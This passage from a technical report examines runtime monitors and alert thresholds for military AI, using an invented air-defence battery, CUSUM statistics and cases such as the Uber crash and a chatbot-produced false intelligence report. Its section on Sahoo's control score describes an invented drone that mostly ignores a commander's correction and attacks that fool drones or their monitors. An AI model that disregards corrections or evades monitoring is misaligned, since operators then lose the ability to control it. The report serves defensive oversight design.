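Finally, the analyst asks why the operator might intervene too late. The monitor may have waited for one more radar reading, another track may have needed attention, or the veto may have been slow to reach the launcher. Only the wait for another reading matters when choosing a monitor. To shorten it, the analyst looks for something observable by the time the wrong label appears that would look different if the label were right.

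A missing IFF reply fails that test because a hostile aircraft gives no friendly reply either. A friendly reply from a track labelled hostile passes it, and a monitor can detect the contradiction from a single reading. A flight plan that matches the track may be available minutes earlier. Drift in the radar's calibration may appear even earlier, but it shows only that labels in general are less reliable, so the operator would still have to work out which ones are wrong.

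Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their version on an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats, and they say it does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents. Such a demonstration shows that analysts can carry out the method, but not that they find more hazards with it than an experienced crew would list unaided. The designer should therefore probably ask the crew as well.

### What each monitor can detect

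Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check. Some check whether the system is within the operating conditions its designers specified, such as a range of weather or locations. Others check for "out of distribution" inputs, which are inputs unlike the data used to train the model. A third group looks for signs that the model is about to make an error on a particular input, whether or not it resembles the training data.

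Their example is software that finds the runway in images taken during landing, but the distinction matters just as much for the battery. A friendly jet that dives towards it at high speed can be within the specified conditions and resemble thousands of training tracks, yet still be labelled hostile. Neither a monitor for conditions nor one for unfamiliar inputs would raise an alert. Conversely, models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly, and an alert about one of those would be a false alarm.

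For the three kinds of anomaly, the main options are these.

| Anomaly | Monitor | Earliest alert | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Self-check with known answers | At the next scheduled test | Errors that the test cases do not provoke |
| Logic | Range and consistency tests | Within one reading | Wrong labels that break no rule |
| Logic | Comparison of independent channels | When the slower channel finishes | Errors that both channels make |
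| Sensor reading | Disagreement between sensors | When both have measured the object | Errors that affect both sensors |
| Sensor reading | Model uncertainty | Within one reading | Confident errors |
| Sensor reading | Test for unfamiliar inputs | Within one reading, or after several | Errors on familiar inputs |
| Sensor reading | Age of the data | Before the mission | Recent data that are wrong |
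| Behaviour | Limits of area, speed and target type | When the system nears a limit | Wrong actions inside the limits |
| Behaviour | Comparison with the last order | When the action starts | Correct execution of a wrong order |

### Checking the logic

In a self-check, the computer runs recorded tracks with known labels through the AI and compares its answers with those labels. This finds lasting faults, such as a corrupted file or a bad software update. But if the check runs once a minute, a fault that begins just after a check can go undetected for almost a minute, which is longer than the battery's hypothetical 40-second limit. The AI can also pass every check and still mislabel the next aircraft.

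Range and consistency tests are faster, because they apply fixed rules to each reading. An object labelled a ballistic missile should follow a ballistic path, so a level flight path contradicts the label. The designer must ensure that the rules don't repeat the assumptions that caused the error. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of a system that marks anything approaching at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. Airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military sites. The aircraft approaching the invented battery closes at 250 metres per second, or about 486 knots, so the system would mark it too. A test that only confirmed its speed would count as support for the wrong label.

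The article argues that such a system hasn't failed, since it does what its code prescribes, and that the people who use it are responsible. That may be legally right. But a monitor has to treat identifying threats, rather than executing the code, as the system's intended function, or it would never report a bad rule.

Unstable labels are another sign. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that flags labels that flip back and forth, objects that vanish and objects of implausible size. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a light that is green above 50 per cent and red below it, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50. Engineers can steady the light by requiring a larger change before it switches. In the battery, the same fix would remove the evidence that the AI could barely decide between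 two labels. The monitor should therefore read the labels before the software smooths them for the screen.

Comparing independent channels requires a second classifier, preferably one with different training data and a different method. The fewer errors the two share, the more the comparison helps. Suppose each mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same aircraft once in a million friendly aircraft. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong once in 2,000, and the second classifier will only halve the number of undetected errors. Two models trained on the same recordings are likely to share many errors, even if different companies built them.

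The comparison must also produce an alert. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the US Navy shot down one of its own jets. According to the investigation, the carrier group got its first indication that something was seriously wrong when its military lawyer saw "blue tracks", the usual marking for friendly forces, on a contact previously identified as an anti-ship missile. A voice on the radio then called for the shooting to stop. For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire. The two channels showed conflicting identifications on screen, but someone with authority still had to notice the conflict and act on it.

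### Checking how the system reads its sensors

Petrov compared the satellite warning with ground radars, which showed nothing. A monitor can make the same kind of comparison automatically, but it should count a missing detection as disagreement only when the sensor ought to be able to detect the object. If an aircraft is still below a second radar's horizon, for example, the missing detection isn't evidence for or against the label.

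Slow drift calls for a different calculation. The cumulative sum, one of eight detectors that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare, adds up small deviations until they become significant:

*g* = max(0, previous *g* + *e* − *v* − *k*).

Here *e* is the latest deviation, *v* is its normal average and *k* is an allowance for noise. Suppose two radars normally differ by 0.1 degrees on an aircraft's bearing, and the allowance is also 0.1. If drift raises the difference to 0.4 degrees, each reading adds 0.2 to the sum, and an alarm set at 2 sounds after ten readings. A single outlying reading of 1.2 degrees adds only 1, which normal readings gradually cancel out.

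Ten readings from a radar that updates every 4 seconds take 40 seconds. That is all the time available to warn of a wrong label, but only a small part of the ten minutes and 40 seconds available when calibration drifts first. The cumulative sum is therefore suitable for monitoring calibration but useless for catching a single mislabelled aircraft.

For a single reading, the monitor can measure how far an input lies from the training data. The simplest method takes each property of a track, such as speed or height, subtracts the training average, divides by the standard deviation, then squares the results and adds them up. A track that is three standard deviations faster and three lower than average scores 3² + 3² = 18. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for properties that vary together. Mittag and colleagues note that it assumes the normal data form roughly one oval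 cloud. If the training tracks consist of high airliners and low helicopters, the average height lies between them, where almost nothing flies, and a strange object at that height would look normal.

Old data can mislead a system even when every sensor works. The strike on the school in Minab is the most serious recent example. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, summarises Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to that account, satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade. An analyst noted some of them as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign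 who blame the human analysts behind the target list.

Whoever was to blame, software could easily have checked when someone last verified each target and raised an alert if that was too long ago. Albergotti describes a review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which people who noticed an anomaly would normally ask for software to compare old and new images. But a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to notice one. Automatically comparing images for every target with an old verification date would not require a reviewer to suspect a problem first. It might also help with a shortage of staff. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

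However, an analyst can easily defeat a date check by accident. If they confirm an entry by copying the old description, the date becomes recent but the error stays. The monitor should use the date of the underlying image or observation and search connected databases for contradictions. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, has since added upgrades meant to make the system re-review its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

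### Why a model can be wrong and confident

Most classifiers report a confidence score with each label, and it is tempting to raise an alert whenever the score is low. The trouble is that the score can be high when the label is wrong. A typical classifier gives each label it knows a raw score *z* and converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

confidence in label *i* = e^*zᵢ* ÷ (e^*z₁* + e^*z₂* + … + e^*zₙ*).

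Suppose the labels are missile, aircraft and drone, and the raw scores for a track are 6, 1 and 0. The confidence in "missile" is about 99 per cent. Another track resembles none of the three, and its raw scores are −4, −9 and −10. The confidence in "missile" is again about 99 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The confidence can therefore be high whenever one label fits much better than the others, even if none of them fits.

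Developers can calibrate a model so that labels given 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. But they do this on test data, and the calibration may not hold for inputs unlike that data. Even on familiar inputs, one in ten of these labels would be wrong.

Other measures of uncertainty avoid part of the problem. Engineers can train several models and see how much their answers differ, since models that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on strange ones. They can also use the size of the raw scores, which is lost in the conversion to percentages. Neither method is sure to work, because models with similar training can agree on a wrong answer, and a wrong label can have a large raw score.

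*TriScore* (2026) compares detectors in tests that include photographs and handwritten digits from classes the model never saw in training. Each detector is set to identify 95 per cent of one group, known or unknown, correctly, and the test measures how much of the other group it gets wrong. Averaged over four datasets, the error is about 51 per cent both for the model's own confidence and for a detector that uses the raw scores, and 50 per cent for the purpose-built method that the paper proposes. All of them did far better on the digits than on the photographs. Confidence is a poor alarm, but the alternatives were hardly better on this test, so a designer should not assume that a more sophisticated detector has solved the problem.

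### How well monitors for unfamiliar inputs perform

The published test closest to the battery's situation concerns car radar. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) degraded the radar by removing receiver channels and adding noise, then checked whether measures of model uncertainty could distinguish the degraded data from normal data. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. One method scored between 0.974 and 0.991, and another between 0.941 and 0.959.

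These are good results, but AUROC averages over every alarm setting, including many that would be useless in practice. *RAPT* (2026), which tests monitors for humanoid robots, fixes the setting so that false alarms occur in 0.5 per cent of simulated episodes. Several monitors that separated normal and abnormal episodes reasonably well overall caught far fewer anomalies at that setting, because the strangest normal episodes looked much like the mildest anomalies. A weapon's monitor would face the same overlap if it had to keep false alarms rare.

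Tests on language models show that a monitor can miss many more failures when it is set to raise very few false alarms. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measured how many cases of harmful or unintended behaviour monitors caught at several false alarm rates. A separate model that screens for bad behaviour caught 33.7 per cent when 0.5 per cent of acceptable cases raised an alarm, and 44.1 per cent when 2 per cent did. Adding a Mahalanobis test raised the share caught to 56.3 per cent at the 2 per cent false alarm rate, but only to 34.9 per cent at the 0.5 per cent rate. One uncertainty score, used alone, caught nothing at the 0.5 per cent rate.

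*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors' false alarm rates when each is set to catch 95 per cent of anomalous moments in simulated control tasks, including a moon lander and the video game Breakout. The best detector raised false alarms on 12.8 per cent of normal moments, the fifth best on 22 per cent, and the rest on more. At the best rate, a monitor checking one track every second would raise about five false alarms in 40 seconds. Requiring several suspicious readings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay warnings.

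Computing time is a smaller problem, but it can add up when there are many tracks. One of the detectors in that comparison took 4 to 117 milliseconds per step. That is negligible for a single track, even when only 2 seconds remain for detection. But processing a hundred tracks one after another at 117 milliseconds each would take nearly 12 seconds, so the designer would need more processors or a simpler test.

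Some anomalies are hard to detect at any setting. Mittag and colleagues injected nine kinds of fault into the moon lander simulation. Several detectors reliably found corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime, but were much less reliable on delayed observations, where the data are correct but late. The battery would have the same problem if its radar feed lagged, because every position would look plausible. With a 4-second lag, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would be a kilometre from its position on the screen. A simple comparison of time stamps could reveal the lag, provided the radar stamps each reading when it takes it.

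Researchers use the term "false-positive rate at 95 per cent" for two opposite errors, so anyone comparing such figures should check which error they count. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, it is the share of normal moments that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95 per cent of the anomalies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. A supplier's figure of 20 per cent could therefore mean that a fifth of normal readings raise a false alarm, or that the monitor misses a fifth of the anomalies.

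None of these tests used military radar tracks, and the results vary too much between datasets for a designer to apply their figures to a new system. The tests are most useful for deciding what to ask a supplier to measure, such as the share of anomalies its system catches at a false alarm rate the battery can tolerate, using recordings from the kind of airspace where the battery will operate.

### Checking behaviour

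A behaviour monitor compares what the system does with fixed limits, such as a permitted area, a maximum speed or a list of target types. It can do this without information about how the AI reached its decision. To be useful, it has to alert before the system crosses a limit. If a drone boat is 200 metres from the edge of its area and heading straight for it at 10 metres per second, the monitor can calculate that the boat will cross in 20 seconds. Larwood and colleagues suggest a safety margin around the expected operating conditions, though they warn that the edge of those conditions can be hard to detect. A condition such as "cluttered airspace" is harder to define than a boundary on a map.

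The battery's most important behaviour is the launch, but an alert at launch comes too late. The monitor therefore has to watch the preparations, such as the assignment of a missile to a track. If the permitted targets exclude aircraft in a civil air corridor, assigning a missile to such an aircraft should raise an alert at once.

The monitor should also compare the battery's behaviour with the operator's last order. A battery that fires after a veto has malfunctioned, but an alert at that point is too late to save the aircraft. To allow an earlier alert, the launcher could acknowledge each veto. The invented battery takes 1 second to cancel a launch, so if no acknowledgement arrives within that second, the monitor can raise an alert while there may still be time to try to stop the missile another way.

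Comparing a system's behavior with its orders does not catch a mistaken order. In California, a drone boat under tow capsized a support boat, and the Navy's preliminary finding suggests that an inadvertent command started the drone boat's engine. If so, the drone boat was following its last order, and the comparison would have found nothing wrong. A rule that the engine must stay off under tow would have caught the mistake, whatever the source of the command.

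### A wrong answer in a normal report

Sometimes an AI system's error reaches people who never see the system's console. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it.

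The details come from unnamed sources (four, according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*), and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to requests for comment. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes the sequence of events. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

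The military prepared to board the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called the operation off. One source said the report had "almost started a war". It is still unclear what the ship was really carrying.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because a chatbot's answer is easy to recognize on a screen but looked like an ordinary report once it was in the standard format. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while having "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

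The most useful warning to send with the report would have been a note on where its central claim came from. Beside the cargo identification, it could have read: "Inferred by a chatbot from the manifest and signals intelligence. No analyst has checked it against the sources." A link to the manifest would have let readers check the identification. Neither the note nor the link depends on the software detecting that the answer is wrong, which is a big advantage over a confidence score. The reporting system would have to attach the note automatically, since an analyst might forget it and a chatbot might drop it while rewriting the text.

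A general label such as "AI-assisted" would be weaker. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the military's GenAI.mil service within five months. If most reports carry the label, readers will soon stop looking at it. The line should appear only beside an important claim that nobody has checked, and someone should have to check that claim before anyone orders a ship to be boarded. It is uncertain whether this would have stopped the operation earlier, because the public accounts do not describe what checks the report went through or show whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had inferred the identification itself.

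### One score for several measures

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes building this kind of record into military AI agents, systems that interpret instructions, make plans and use tools with some independence. Each of the agent's beliefs would carry a tag identifying the sensor feeds, reports or reasoning behind it. If one source proved false, the operator could find every conclusion that depended on it.

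Sahoo also proposes a Control Quality Score, which is the lowest of six measures of human control, each ranging from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). Sahoo illustrates it with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing.

| Measure | What it tracks | Alert line | Start | 23 min | 28 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | Whether the agent understands instructions as the operator meant them | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
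| Correction impact | How much behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change ordered | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Epistemic alignment | How closely the agent's confidence in key assessments matches the operator's | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Irreversibility remaining | How much of the agent's allowance for irreversible actions is left | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Synchronisation freshness | How recently the operator and agent confirmed a shared picture | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
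| Swarm coherence | The share of agents that respond and behave as ordered | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Control Quality Score** | The lowest of the six | | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** |

Above 0.8 the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the operator checks the agents more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they need explicit permission for each action, and below 0.2 they enter a safe state.

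At 23 minutes, an adversary feeds the drones false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them accept it. Epistemic alignment and the score both fall to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one of them mostly continues as before. At 28 minutes the score is 0.58, and the system restricts all eight drones to reversible actions.

The lowest measure, at 0.64, is still above its own alert line of 0.6, and none of the six individual alerts would sound. Only the composite score raises the response level, which is an argument for having one. But all six alert lines are below 0.8, so the composite will always react before any individual alert does, even when the cause is harmless. A drone that has used slightly more than a fifth of its allowance for irreversible actions would put the mission on elevated monitoring when nothing is wrong, although the alert line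 for that measure is 0.3.

The minimum also doesn't show how many things are going wrong. Two measures fell together at 28 minutes, but epistemic alignment alone sets the score of 0.58, which would be the same even if the drone had obeyed the correction perfectly. The score therefore doesn't reflect the combined effect of the two measures, contrary to what Sahoo writes. The operator needs to see all six measures to know whether there is one problem or several, and Sahoo's proposed dashboard shows them.

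The correction measure is also doubtful, because the way it is scaled decides whether the operator is alerted to a drone that is mostly ignoring an order. The disobedient drone made only 40 per cent of the change ordered, yet its measure is 0.67, which is above the alert line and so triggers no alert. That figure follows if the target is 60 per cent of the change. But the starting value of 0.92 implies a target of 100 per cent. With that target, the measure and the whole score would have fallen to 0.40, and the operator would have received an alert.

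Sahoo's thresholds are proposed rather than measured, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that the system could overload operators. The paper's scenario is also much slower than the battery's. Epistemic alignment requires the operator to state a level of confidence in each key assessment, which may be practical during a long surveillance mission but not in 40 seconds. The battery could more easily use the correction measure, by checking in exercises that every veto stops the launch.

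An adversary may target the monitor as well as the AI. The attack might keep an anomaly from raising an alert, but Sahoo concentrates on attacks that make a healthy system look unreliable so that it restricts itself. An attacker could disarm the battery, for example, by causing its monitor to stop every engagement. Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret, varying them within approved limits and including such attacks in tests. However, an operator who doesn't know what triggers an alert will find it harder to judge whether to believe it.

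## Setting the alert threshold

A monitor usually produces a number that rises as the system looks less normal. Someone has to choose the alert threshold, which is the level at which the monitor alerts the operator. For a given monitor, a lower threshold produces earlier alerts but also more false alarms, because chance fluctuations cross it more often.

*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) notes that with no limit on false alarms, the best rule would be to declare a detection in the very first frame. A monitor that followed this rule would have no delay, but it would be worthless. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, warn that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes long delays. A designer therefore needs to know how many seconds of delay a given reduction in false alarms would add. Sequential detection, the branch of statistics that deals with decisions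 made while data are still arriving, provides a way to estimate this.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is the CUSUM rule, a general version of the cumulative sum that detects drift in the radar's calibration. It starts by turning each reading into a measure of evidence:

evidence = ln(probability of the reading if there is an anomaly ÷ probability of the reading if all is well).

The result is positive when the reading is more typical of an anomaly and negative when it is more typical of normal operation. The rule adds each result to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it would go negative, and raises an alert when the sum reaches the threshold.

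Suppose the invented battery's monitor measures once a second how badly a track fits its label. Readings average 0 in normal operation and 1 during an anomaly, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the readings are normally distributed, the evidence for an anomaly from each reading is that reading minus 0.5. The anomaly begins at second 4.

| Second | Reading | Evidence | Running sum |
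|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Without the reset, the sum would fall to about −1,800 after an hour of normal operation, because the evidence averages −0.5 a second. During an anomaly, the sum would then take another hour just to return to zero.

### What an earlier alert costs

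Two quantities determine the delay. One is γ, the mean time between false alarms, counted in samples. The other is *D*, the average evidence per sample once the anomaly has begun, which is 0.5 in the battery. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established the first-order result:

average detection delay ≈ ln(γ) ÷ *D*.

The chance that noise alone ever lifts a sum from zero to a height *h* is at most e^−*h*. CUSUM in effect starts a new sum at every sample and raises an alert when any of them reaches the threshold. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, Lorden showed that if each sum has at most a 1-in-γ chance of ever causing a false alarm, the combined rule runs for at least γ samples on average before it raises one. A threshold of ln(γ) is high enough to meet that condition. After the anomaly begins, the sum climbs by about *D* per sample, so it takes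 about ln(γ) ÷ *D* samples to reach the threshold.

The table applies this to the battery, where a typical operator leaves the monitor 17 seconds to raise an alert. The last column is a separate estimate of how many alerts would come too late in this example.

| False alarms | γ (seconds) | Threshold | Average delay | Alerts later than 17 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 86,400 | 11.4 | about 23 s | about 70% |
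| One an hour | 3,600 | 8.2 | about 16 s | about 40% |
| One every ten minutes | 600 | 6.4 | about 13 s | about 20% |

Only the hourly and ten-minute settings fit the budget on average. Even with these, many alerts come late because the evidence builds up more slowly on some occasions than others. A supplier who quotes an average delay of 16 seconds against a budget of 17 has not shown that the monitor is fast enough.

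Halving the false alarm rate adds only ln(2) ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 seconds, to the average delay, but cutting the delay by the same amount doubles the rate. When operators are slow, the monitor has 2 seconds to raise an alert. Lowering the threshold enough to meet that limit would cause a false alarm about every 3 seconds. To keep false alarms to one an hour with a 2-second delay, *D* must rise to ln(3,600) ÷ 2, or about 4.1. The readings would then have to shift by almost three standard deviations during an anomaly instead of one, which requires a better sensor or a better monitor, whatever the threshold. Evidence from independent sources adds up, so eight separate sensors as good as the present one would nearly be enough. Since 2 seconds is again an average, *D* would have to be higher still for most alerts to arrive in time.

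Simulations in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (2025) support the same conclusion. CUSUM had the shortest delay when it always used the more informative of two kinds of observation. A rule that limited the better kind to about half the time came next, ahead of one that picked between the two at random. The rule with the limit could be useful for a battery that can't keep its best radar on every track.

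Better processing of the same readings would not remove the tradeoff between early alerts and false alarms. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Moustakides proved in 1986 that, at any false alarm rate, CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, the worst-case average delay. A supplier who promises earlier alerts without more false alarms must therefore be using more evidence or wasting less of it.

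A common alternative is to require several suspicious readings in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this on monitors for language models, resetting the threshold each time to keep the false alarm rate at 5 per cent. Requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flags allowed a lower threshold, but the first alarm came no earlier because it could sound only after the last of those flags.

### Where the formula goes wrong

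The proof assumes that readings are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change is abrupt and lasting. Radar readings taken a second apart share the same weather, viewing angle and interference, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent readings. The theory extends to dependent data, as the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes, but the designer must then know how the readings depend on one another. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that data from AI systems may keep shifting after the change.

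A faint anomaly also takes longer to detect. If a mislabelled aircraft shifted the battery's readings by 0.5 instead of 1, *D* would fall to a quarter of its value, and the average delay at one false alarm an hour would be about 65 seconds. The designer has to decide the smallest anomaly the monitor must catch and state the delay for an anomaly of that size.

Even when the assumptions hold, the formula is rough. It is most accurate when false alarms are very rare, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that it leaves out two effects. The sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, which adds to the delay, and a threshold of ln(γ) gives fewer false alarms than one per γ samples. In the battery example, a threshold of 6.4 should allow a false alarm every ten minutes according to the formula, but a closer calculation gives about one an hour. The designer could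 therefore lower the threshold somewhat and still keep to one an hour, though about a fifth of alerts would come after 17 seconds. According to *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, the error from ignoring the jump matters most when normal and abnormal readings are far apart, as they would be with *D* at 4.1. It's best to use the formula for a first estimate and set the final threshold by simulation and trial.

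Stating the false alarm rate as a percentage can mislead too, because 0.1 per cent at one sample a second means 86 false alarms a day. The battery figures also treat all the readings as one stream. If the monitor checked 20 tracks separately and the limit for the whole battery were one false alarm an hour, each track could have only one every 20 hours. The average delay would then be about 22 seconds, which is again longer than the time allowed.

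False alarms come at irregular intervals. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the waiting time for one is roughly exponential, so with an average of one an hour, about a third of hours would have none and about a quarter would have two or more. A commander may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm during a mission. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor with such a limit. The monitor also has a setting that gives earlier alerts but raises the chance of false alarms, with a calculated bound on the increase.

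Real monitors can be much slower than the formula predicts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the formula to a monitor that checks a language model's output for invented claims as the model writes. The paper measures delay in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a false alarm every 100 tokens and *D* at about 3.5, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Including the missed onsets raised the delay to 56 to 66 tokens. The main reason was that the detector's score used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. If the battery's monitor used the same share of its evidence, its 16-second delay would become more than 70 seconds.

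This is a single preprint about text, so the ratio may not apply to radar, but the difference between the two ways of counting delay certainly does. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which tests monitors for robots, averages detection time only over the failures a monitor catches. A monitor that catches only obvious failures will look fast by that measure, so a buyer should ask what share of failures it catches before the deadline.

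A threshold can also perform differently in use than in the tests that set it. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors for robots controlled by AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor's threshold was set for 5 per cent false alarms, but it averaged 26.5 per cent on new runs. All 262 failures in the data had also run to the time limit, so a score could look good just by tracking how long a run lasted. Correcting for run length lowered one score's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. The battery's monitor could likewise look better than it is if mislabelled tracks happen to last longer than others in the recordings.

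### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

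| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Her label switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and begins a 1-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow gradually |
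| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Uber's car held back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, a delay the company called "action suppression". Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, so the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact when it could have come 1.2 seconds before.

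The extra second probably would not have saved the pedestrian by itself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped short of her by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, which was up to about 2 seconds before impact. The software had not yet recognised an emergency by then. A warning at 1.2 seconds before impact might still have let the operator swerve or slow the car, but she would first have had to look up and understand the scene. She was streaming a video on her phone and had been looking down for most of the last 6 seconds. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

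The software had also lost time earlier, because whenever the label changed, it dropped the pedestrian's tracking history and treated her as a new object. As a result, it never built up the evidence that she was crossing the road. CUSUM also resets, but only when the evidence points back to normal.

Uber's worry about false alarms was a sensible reason to delay hard braking, which can injure people, but a much weaker reason to delay a sound, which only makes the operator glance up. The company could have set a lower threshold for the alert than for the brakes. The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and an alert at that point would have left about 2 seconds before the deadline for stopping. It isn't clear how many false alarms such a rule would have raised on an ordinary street.

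Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false detections. However, it was by then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, and the car in Tempe had approached the pedestrian at about 45, so the result may not hold at the higher speed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time. Most of that gain probably came from better use of the evidence, since removing the delay accounts for only one second.

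### How many alerts are true

An alert can arrive in time and still very likely be false, so the designer should also check the precision, the share of alerts that are true, at each threshold.

Suppose the battery has one real anomaly in 30 days and its monitor detects 95 per cent of anomalies. At one false alarm an hour, the operator would receive 720 false alarms and on average 0.95 true alerts, so about one alert in 760 would be true. At one false alarm a day, about 3 per cent of alerts would be true, but the average delay at that setting is 23 seconds, which is too slow.

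Detecting every anomaly would hardly help, since only one alert in 721 would be true. For half the alerts to be true, the battery could have only about one false alarm a month. At the present *D*, that would make the average delay about 30 seconds, leaving 10 seconds for an operator who typically needs 23.

With this monitor the designer must therefore choose between alerts that are usually late and alerts that are nearly always false, and a long run of false alarms tends to weaken operators' response. Better evidence eases both problems. If *D* rose from 0.5 to about 0.9, the monitor could keep to one false alarm a month with an average delay of 17 seconds. This estimate should be treated with some suspicion, because it relies on the noise behaving as assumed even in events that occur only once a month, and a test lasting a few days would provide little evidence about those.

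### Choosing by cost

One way to settle on a threshold is to choose the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = false alarms × cost of each + late or missed warnings × cost of each.

These are the options for the battery over 30 days, with the false alarm rates from the formula and the estimated share of late alerts.

| Setting | False alarms | Chance that the warning is late or missed |
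|---|---|---|
| One a day | 30 | about 72% |
| One an hour | 720 | about 43% |
| One every ten minutes | 4,320 | about 24% |

Moving from one false alarm a day to one an hour adds 690 false alarms and cuts the chance of a late or missed warning by about 29 percentage points. This is worthwhile if a late or missed warning is more than about 2,400 times as harmful as a false alarm. Moving from one an hour to one every ten minutes is worthwhile only if it is more than about 19,000 times as harmful. The hourly setting is therefore the best of the three for any ratio in between.

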